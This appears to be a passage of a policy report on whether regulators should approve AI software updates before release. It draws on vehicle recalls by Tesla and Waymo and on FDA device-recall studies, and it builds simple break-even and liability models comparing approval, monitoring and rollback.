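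Most federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so a car can meet all of them even if its software drives badly. Faults in driving software therefore usually fall under a broader duty. A manufacturer that finds a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must report it to NHTSA, tell the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. It must normally report within five working days of deciding that such a defect exists.

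As in China, this counts as a recall even if the repair arrives wirelessly. InsideEVs reported in 2021 that, after Tesla sent out one update without a recall, NHTSA wrote that a maker must file a recall notice whenever it uses an over-the-air update to reduce such a risk. The rule is meant to stop companies from quietly repairing dangerous software. But a company can release the repair before filing the notice, and NHTSA does not have to approve the repair.

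Since the deadline runs from the company's own decision, a company that is slow to recognize a defect also reports it late. NHTSA can speed this up by opening an investigation. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked the driverless taxi company Waymo for every relevant change to its driving system since March 2020, and for any it might make in the next 120 days. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. An investigation may therefore give NHTSA advance notice of an update, but the company still doesn't need permission to release it.

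Congress could change how vehicle software updates are regulated. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in 2026 that transportation unions opposed an autonomous vehicle bill because of safety concerns. A federal law would affect updates directly if it required companies to revise their safety evidence before each release. It could also override state permits such as California's.

### Tesla's weekend of false braking

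Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 of its car software to customers who were testing an unfinished version of Full Self-Driving. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update could break the connection between two computer chips when a parked car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently, and the car could miscalculate the velocity of other vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked unnecessarily.

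Customers began to complain on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla canceled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By that evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on a recall on Tuesday and filed its report on Friday, October 29. By then, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected version. NHTSA's database later listed 11,728 cars, according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

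This repair was unusually fast because drivers could hardly miss the fault, engineers could reproduce it at will, and Tesla had sent the update only to a test group. The quick response had a small drawback, because some drivers went without automatic emergency braking until the new version arrived. A regulator's review might not have prevented the problem, since a test would have found it only if somebody had let the car enter sleep mode first.

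The same testers had received a more questionable update a year earlier. On October 20, 2020, Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass some stop signs without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) records that the company met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided the next day to disable the function through a recall. The function had been available for 15 months. Tesla could have switched it off within days, but the cars were working as designed, so the company had no malfunction to report.

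### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and stay stopped until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds in. In 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. An older feature made the taxis move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the taxi set off again.

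| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo begins to release the faulty version, which reaches much of the fleet in mid-September |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a correction |
| November 5–17 | The correction reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| December 2 | Waymo decides on a recall |
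| December 10 | Waymo files its recall report |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate |

When it filed the report, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations caused by the fault and no collisions.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report that showed a taxi in Atlanta driving around a school bus near children who were getting off, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. It also seems to have been unaware of the fix. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on November 24, on behalf of NHTSA's defects office, whether the company had made a software fix and would file a recall for it. The fix had reached the whole fleet a week earlier.

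Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had already concluded that the fix didn't work. In a letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five had come after Waymo's assurance on November 5 that updates were in place, and in one case a student was still in the road.

Those five are weaker evidence than they seem, because some or all of the taxis may still have had the old software. The 19 violations took place between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish sending out the correction until November 17. It would have been more accurate to tell the district that the correction was on its way.

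Later violations are harder to explain. The district reported one on December 1, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests, then recorded two or three more violations afterwards. The total was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

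The rate of violations fell. Austin recorded about 1.5 a week up to November 14, then five in total over the next nine weeks. If three of those weeks were holidays, that is about 0.8 per school week. At the old rate, the district would have had about nine violations in six school weeks, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 12% of the time. The correction probably helped, but there were too few violations to prove it.

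At least one later violation had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On January 12, 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles passed the bus too. Correcting the prediction software would not have prevented the assistant's mistake, and testing the software alone would not have found it.

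Some violations may predate the faulty release. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025. Any before August 20 must have had another cause.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry almost 11 months after the recall. It covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine both the correction and the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the correction. The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the period after the correction was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before it and 25 in the 30 school weeks after, most would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Outsiders cannot check whether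 the rate fell, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that a taxi passed another Austin bus on March 25, so any improvement came at least four months after the correction.

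A comparison with human drivers would also help. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But Waymo has far fewer cars in the city than residents do, so a fair comparison would use illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters per vehicle.

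### Keeping vehicles off the road until the repair

Before a company has a repair for faulty software, it can reduce the harm by limiting where or when its vehicles drive. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its taxis would obey the law. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service once it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

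Waymo acted more cautiously in two cases in 2026. In one, on April 20, an empty Waymo taxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that, the same day, the company restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction was the interim remedy for the 3,791 recalled vehicles while Waymo developed a permanent one. NHTSA (2026) accepted the filing but told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

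In the other case, Waymo's first response did not fully solve the problem. On April 11 and 19, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles received information about planned closures and responded to them. But on May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had failed to recognize the construction zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

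The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had dealt with the underlying causes. It decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on June 8, began updating them on June 16, started to return to freeways on June 25, and finished the updates on June 29. The restriction reduced Waymo's business and inconvenienced passengers for more than five weeks, but it let the company take time over the software without leaving people exposed to the fault.

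### How long a harmful version stays in use

The dates in recall reports make it possible to see where the time went.

| | Tesla, false braking | Waymo, school buses | Waymo, construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to first known event | Less than a day | 33 days | Unknown |
| First known event to start of software repair | 1 day | 44 days | 66 days |
| Start of repair to nearly all vehicles | 4 days or less | 12 days | 13 days |

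In the school-bus case, Waymo began sending out the correction six days after deciding to do so. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company was working out that scattered incidents had a common cause. Wireless updates speed up the repair but do much less to speed up the diagnosis.

Exposure also depends on the number of vehicles. Tesla's faulty version was in use for about a day and a half on 11,704 cars, or at most about 18,000 vehicle-days. Waymo's was on up to 3,067 vehicles for about eight weeks after reaching much of the fleet, or roughly 175,000 vehicle-days. By this rough measure, the Waymo fault had about ten times the exposure with about a quarter of the vehicles. The gap in distance driven was probably wider, since a taxi covers far more miles a day than a private car. These figures measure only the opportunity for harm, not its severity, and false braking and passing a school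 bus are not equally dangerous.

In the construction-zone case, the fault's starting date is uncertain. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, and Waymo did not link the fault to a particular update, so it may have existed for four years before anyone noticed it.

Recall reports make correction after release look better than it is, because they leave out every fault that nobody noticed. Suppose a company releases ten harmful updates. It corrects six after two days and two after 60 days, and the other two are still in use a year later because nobody has detected the harm. The average correction time in the eight recall reports would be 16.5 days, but the average for all ten updates would already be about 86 days and would keep rising.

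Detecting a software fault also depends on whether anyone is recording the vehicles' behavior. Austin had put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024 to catch human drivers who passed illegally, and those cameras recorded the taxis doing the same. If the software had started to leave pedestrians slightly less room at crosswalks, there might have been no comparable record. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but they may not have to report an illegal pass that hurts nobody.

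The companies write these chronologies themselves and have good reason to describe a fast repair in detail. Tesla described one weekend almost hour by hour, but its report on the rolling stop skips from the release in October 2020 to the meetings with NHTSA in January 2022. NHTSA could reduce this bias by requiring the same dates in every software recall report, including the date of the first complaint and the date the company first suspected a defect.

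### California's permits

California requires an approval that federal law does not, mainly for initial deployment. A company may not deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved its application, under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. The department adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and some provisions took effect later.

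In California, a company first tests with a safety driver and then without one. It must drive 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, and submit a safety case, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies have also needed the DMV's permission to extend a driverless service to new areas.

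There is little sign that the DMV reviews ordinary software releases in advance. Waymo sent its school bus correction to all affected driverless vehicles, and its recall report mentions only decisions by its own committees. The same is true of the freeway repair in June 2026, after the DMV had adopted the new rules. A recall report need not list state approvals, so this evidence is only suggestive.

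Regulators will miss some of the riskiest changes if they base permission mainly on where a vehicle drives. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, changed how its taxis predicted other road users' behavior but didn't require them to drive anywhere new. China's list of technical parameters can also miss risky changes.

The new rules do more to help the state find faults after release. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also demand information about risky behavior, and companies must report more events, including system failures and vehicles that get stuck. The regulator could learn of a fault like the one involving school buses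 from a few such notices, before a video reached the news.

The DMV can also withdraw part of what it has allowed. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on November 17, 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Waymo had returned to freeways with its repaired software less than five months earlier, though the timing alone does not show that the repair failed. Waymo can still update its taxis without a federal review, but no new version can drive on a California freeway until the DMV allows it.

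## When approval before release makes people safer

Tesla corrected its false-braking update within days, while Waymo took almost three months to correct its school-bus fault. A regulator's review could have prevented far more harm in Waymo's case, if it had caught the fault. A simple model can show how long a review can take before the delay causes more harm than the review prevents.

### A break-even model

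The model has six quantities, and their example values are invented. Harm and benefit are measured in the same unit, such as one missed diagnosis caused or prevented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of updates that are harmful | 0.1 |
| s | Chance that review catches a harmful update | 0.8 |
| h | Harm per day from a harmful update | 5 |
| m | Days a harmful update would stay in use without review | Varies |
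| g | Benefit per day from a good update | 1 |
| d | Days that review takes | Varies |

If review never rejects a good update, it does more good than harm when

q·s·h·m > (1 − q)·g·d.

In this example, ten of 100 updates are harmful and review catches eight of them. Together, those eight would have caused 40 units of harm per day in use. Review also delays the 90 good updates, which loses 90 units of benefit per day. Review therefore does more good than harm if it takes less than 40/90, or about 44%, of the time that a harmful update would otherwise stay in use.

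If people would find a fault within 30 days anyway, review before release makes them safer only if it takes no more than about 13 days. That limit rises to about 162 days if they would need a year to find the fault, and falls to about 1.3 days if they would need three days.

With the same values, a review of Tesla's false-braking update would have been worthwhile only if it took less than a day. Waymo took 89 days from the start of the faulty release to the end of the repair, which would justify a review of up to about 40 days. The FDA's typical five-month review would be worthwhile only if harmful updates otherwise stayed in use for about 11 months.

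### Rejected updates and irreversible harm

A regulator can also reject a good update by mistake. Let r be the share of good updates it rejects and T the number of days their benefit would have lasted. Review then pays when

q·s·h·m > (1 − q)·g·[(1 − r)·d + r·T].

Suppose the regulator rejects 5% of good updates, each of which would have helped for a year. If harmful updates would also last a year, the longest worthwhile review falls only from 162 days to about 152. But if people would find the faults in 30 days, even an instant review does more harm than good, because across 100 updates it prevents 1,200 units of harm and loses about 1,640 units of benefit.

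FDA rarely refuses a device outright, but patients also lose good updates that makers never develop because of the cost of review. Nobody can count those updates, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that r is close to zero.

The case for reviewing an update before release is stronger when withdrawing it would not undo the harm. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) describes two brands of defibrillator lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart. The FDA had approved both as changes to older devices. Surgeons implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients before the recalls in 2007 and 2011, and investigators linked them to several deaths. A recall does not remove leads that are already implanted. Software can do similar damage, for example by draining an implant's battery so that the patient needs surgery.

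The model can include this as a one-off harm, I, that occurs soon after release. The left side then becomes q·s·(h·m + I). If I is 100 and people find the fault in three days, the longest worthwhile review rises from 1.3 days to about ten. Deaths alone do not justify the extra term, because both h and g can include them. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a better version awaits approval.

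### What is known about each quantity

The length of review, d, is the best documented of the six. The benefit of a good update, g, and the harm of a bad one, h, are the least known because researchers have seldom measured how AI devices affect patients' health.

There is also no good estimate of q, the share of updates that are harmful. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 resulted from software failures. Changes made after the first release had introduced the defect in 192 of those 242 (79%). But q cannot be calculated from these figures, because FDA did not report how many updates makers released. The same 192 recalls could have come from 1,000 updates or 100,000. The figures are also nearly 30 years old.

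Dubin and colleagues followed 373 high-risk devices and found 10,776 approved modifications and 193 recalls. Even if a different modification had caused each recall, fewer than 2% of the modifications would have led to one. That is a rough upper limit on the share of modifications that caused harm that got past review and was later noticed. It is weak evidence about AI, because two-thirds of the modifications were changes to manufacturing processes.

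In one study, each additional modification to a device per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Frequent changes may cause faults, but devices that many hospitals use may also be modified more often and scrutinized more closely, which could lead to more recalls.

The approval requirement probably affects the value of q. Makers may test more carefully if they expect a review, and the harm this prevents is a benefit of review that the model leaves out. But they might test less if they rely on the regulator to find problems.

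### Why recalls say little about review

Recalls of approved devices may give some indication of how often review fails. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of those recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

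The study, published in *JAMA Health Forum*, suggests that review misses some faults that soon show up in use. But the study is not enough to calculate s, the share of harmful products that review catches, because s also depends on how many the FDA stopped. If the FDA had missed these 60 harmful devices and stopped 240 others, s would be 80%, but it would be 20% if the FDA had stopped only 15.

Recalls are an imperfect count of failures. Someone has to notice a fault before a device can be recalled, so a closely monitored product can look worse than a neglected one. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, perhaps because they sold more units or monitored them more closely. Some recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards that had little to do with AI. The study also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, which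 could include many fixes for faults.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation before clearance, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. Requiring clinical validation might raise s, although companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Makers recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. After allowing for other differences, the researchers could not rule out that missing evidence had no effect.

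Clinical studies would not catch every fault, because even a model that diagnoses perfectly in a test can be part of a program that loses scans. Another 2025 study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, including lost scans and scans sent to multiple patients.

Ren and colleagues also report a median of 458 days from approval to recall. This gives a clue about m, and in the example it would justify a review of about 200 days. But the figure is counted from the approval of the whole device, so it overstates patients' exposure to any fault that a later update introduced. Like the vehicle recall reports, it also leaves out faults that nobody found.

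### Stricter and looser rules compared

No study appears to have directly compared AI updates that needed approval with similar updates that did not. The closest evidence comes from changes in how the FDA regulates whole types of device.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established device types that FDA moved into a class with lighter requirements with similar types that stayed where they were. For types moved from the strictest class to the middle one, where makers usually need a 510(k), patent filings and applications to FDA rose by 140% to 315%, and serious adverse events showed no statistically significant increase. Serious adverse events fell significantly for types moved from the middle class to the lowest, where makers generally only have to register their facilities.

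One explanation is that makers could no longer defend themselves in lawsuits by pointing to FDA's clearance, which gave them a stronger reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which cannot escape a large damages award through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When FDA lightened the rules for another group of devices after makers had lost that defense, safety did not change detectably.

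These results suggest that approval is not always the best safeguard, but they concern mature products such as ventilator tubing. For many devices in the lowest class, FDA had chosen types with few reported injuries. A retrained neural network, by contrast, can fail in ways that nobody has seen before. The evidence on the move from the strictest class is also less settled. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* reviewed an earlier version of the study and described its adverse-event results for that move as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

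Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the markets for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open arteries, in the United States and the European Union, which required less testing at the time. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets came to Europe ten months earlier. But Europeans knew less about the stents they were buying. Makers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States, compared with 20% of those available only in Europe.

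The researchers used hospital purchases to estimate how much doctors valued this information. In their model, more testing before release would have raised total benefit in Europe by 3% to 7%, and the best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum.

European hospitals learned almost nothing about a stent's quality just from using it, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If monitoring after release had been as informative as a trial and had cost nothing extra, regulators could have shortened testing, and total benefit would have risen by 15% to 18%. Good monitoring should be easier for AI software, which can record its outputs automatically, but somebody still has to collect the correct diagnoses to compare those outputs with.

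A broader comparison also supports stricter testing. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that devices approved in Europe before they were approved in the United States had a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls. This result and the stent study both concern new physical products. A stent stays in the artery, whereas a hospital can replace a bad software version overnight.

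### The economics of approval, withdrawal and liability

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether approval works better than making companies pay for harm afterwards: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

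Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts most of this into mathematics. A company spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident would cause harm H, society wants the company to minimize

x + p(x)·H.

But suppose victims sue only with probability u, and the company has assets A. It then minimizes

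x + p(x)·u·min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If an accident would cause $100 million of harm, the company has $40 million and victims sue half the time, the company takes precautions as though the harm were only $20 million.

In the model, regulation has a different weakness because the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. If lawsuits are at least moderately effective, the best solution is to combine liability with a lower standard than regulation alone would require, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies take more precautions than the standard requires. If lawsuits are too weak, adding liability to the standard brings no benefit.

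For AI, this favors approval most where people cannot trace the harm. A patient whose cancer a model missed may never learn that an update made the model less accurate, so u is close to zero. When a driverless taxi injures someone, the victim knows whom to sue, the car has recorded the event, and a large company can pay. Liability also uses what victims know and costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, as Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for accidents*. But once people sue, estimates put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

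*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds learning over time. In the model, a company first pays for tests, and if it then releases the product, everyone keeps learning from its use. The company earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release it immediately and never withdraw it.

The best policy in the model has three thresholds, each a level of confidence that the product is good. For example, the regulator might allow release at 90%, order withdrawal if confidence later falls below 50%, and abandon pre-release testing if confidence falls below 30%. The threshold for release is the highest because tests can reveal a fault before it hurts the public. After release, it can be worth keeping a doubtful product in use for a while because its use provides more information.

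The right mix of approval, withdrawal and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company that makes it. If the company captures all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm gives it the right incentives without approval. If most of the benefit goes to others, full liability discourages companies from developing good products. The regulator should then be lenient about both approval and withdrawal, and should not use liability.

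Many medical AI updates seem to fit the second case, because a hospital may pay the same for the software after its accuracy improves. But the model's assumptions fit such software poorly. In the model, a product is permanently good or bad, test results are public, and withdrawal is final. An actual update can help one hospital, harm another and become outdated. Companies often keep their test results secret, and they can withdraw software, correct it and release it again. Easy reversal makes early release less risky, but secrecy raises the risk because regulators learn more slowly.

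In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) consider what happens when the most useful information appears only after release but undoing the decision is costly. This describes company mergers better than software updates, which makers can usually reverse cheaply, but it also fits software for implants if correcting a fault requires surgery.

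In American law, approval sometimes takes the place of liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval protects makers of high-risk devices from many claims under state law. If that protection covers an approved update, a mistake by FDA matters more, because patients may be unable to sue over a fault it missed.

### Ways to improve the trade-off

A regulator can improve a gate by changing one or more of the six quantities.

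A fast route for urgent fixes shortens the delay for the updates with the largest daily benefit. Suppose the version in use is causing five units of harm a day and an update would stop it. The update's daily benefit is then five units instead of one. If people would find any new fault within 30 days, the longest worthwhile review falls from about 13 days to less than three. The regulator could let the maker release the fix at once and review it afterwards. To stop makers from using this route for ordinary improvements, the regulator could limit it to correcting the named fault and let the permission expire unless the maker provides full evidence. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar time limit for new AI devices that lack confirmatory data.

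Running a new version silently beside the old one raises s without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes. The software records the new version's results, but doctors see only the old version's. The number of cases matters more than the number of days. Suppose a fault affects one scan in 10,000. A single hospital that reads 200 scans a day has about a 26% chance of encountering the fault within 15 days. Across 100 such hospitals, the chance is about 86% in one day. To save time, experts could check only the scans on which the versions disagree, but they would then miss mistakes that both versions make.

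Silent running cannot show how people will respond to a new version. For example, it cannot show whether nurses would start ignoring a new alarm, because they never hear it. In a car, the test becomes less informative once the two versions' actions differ, because the car does not carry out the new version's action and its consequences are never observed. A maker could run the test while the regulator reviews the rest of the evidence, so that the test adds little to d.

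Staged release lowers h at first, because fewer people use the new version. It works best when repairing a fault takes much longer than noticing it. Suppose a faulty update would cause one incident a day if every vehicle had it, and the company needs ten incidents to recognize the pattern and then 30 days to repair the fault.

| Share of vehicles with the update | Days until the tenth incident | Total incidents before the repair |
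|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 40 |
| 25% | 40 | About 18 |
| 5% | 200 | About 12 |

Releasing the update to 25% of the vehicles first prevents more than half of the incidents. Cutting the share to 5% prevents only about six more incidents, but the company would have to wait 200 days to be reasonably sure of noticing the fault. If the update were good, most customers would get it more than six months late. The first group also has to resemble the rest. The collapsed-lung experiment showed that an update can do well at one hospital and badly at another, so a first stage limited to the maker's preferred hospital could miss the problem.

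Rollback shortens the time a harmful update stays in use, mainly because a company can restore the old version as soon as it suspects a problem, before it understands the cause. Most of the delay in correcting Waymo's school-bus problem came before the company decided on a repair, and an earlier rollback could have saved much of that time. However, nobody will roll back an update if its harm has gone unnoticed, and the old version may also have become dangerous if patients or roads have changed.

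The case for a long review is weaker when a maker can quickly undo a bad update, because mistakes then do less harm. A regulator could therefore offer a shorter review to makers that have shown in a test that they can restore the old version quickly.

Setting the length of review by risk can help more than changing it for all updates. Suppose one-sixth of updates are risky, with a 50% chance of being harmful, and the rest have a 2% chance. Overall, 10% are harmful, as in the original example. If people would find faults in 30 days, a review period that applies to all updates should be no longer than about 13 days. But if the regulator can tell which updates are risky, it can justify up to 120 days for those and up to 2.4 days for the others.

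The FDA already scales its review to risk for high-risk devices, using five main types of application. The most demanding type covers new uses and some major design changes, and it requires clinical data. It made up only 1.2% of the modifications that Dubin and colleagues studied. Makers submitted 61% of design changes through a lighter route meant for minor ones. Yet design was the most common cause of recalls and caused more than half of the most serious ones. One of the two faulty defibrillator leads had gone through this lighter route. The benefits of scaling review to risk therefore depend on who judges the risk and how well they judge it.

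Regulators can also reduce d by approving a change plan in advance, and tests with controlled error rates can raise s even for a long series of updates.

### The regulator's staff and expertise

If makers submit more updates than a regulator can comfortably handle, the wait can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose an office handles one application at a time and can finish 100 a month on average. If both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from application to decision is

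1/(100 − a) months,

where a is the number of applications that arrive each month. With 80 applications, the average is a day and a half. With 95 it is six days, and with 99 it is a month. The last office has 24% more work than the first but takes 20 times as long. Requiring approval for trivial changes can therefore delay important ones, and reviewers who try to keep up by rushing will catch fewer faults.

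More staff would help only if they have the right skills. RDW needed data experts as well as test drivers to assess Tesla's system. A small regulator may not be able to hire such people for every kind of AI it oversees, and a company may know far more about its own model than any reviewer. But a regulator can see faults across many companies. Shavell extends his 1983 model to show that regulation becomes more valuable when the regulator knows of a danger that companies underestimate.

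Regulators can also delegate some of the work. Since 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration has let aircraft companies carry out many tests and certifications themselves, as Henry and colleagues note. This reduces the work for public staff, but the people judging the product then work for the company that wants to sell it. An independent laboratory would have less reason to favor approval, particularly if the regulator chose it and the maker paid a fixed fee.

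Staff who review updates cannot spend the same hours looking for faults in versions already in use. In the original example with 100 updates, two harmful ones get past review. Finding them ten days sooner would prevent 100 units of harm, while shortening review by one day would gain 90. Without review before release, all ten harmful updates would reach users, and finding them ten days sooner would prevent 500 units of harm. An agency like NHTSA, which does not review updates before release, therefore has much more to gain from faster detection than one that does.
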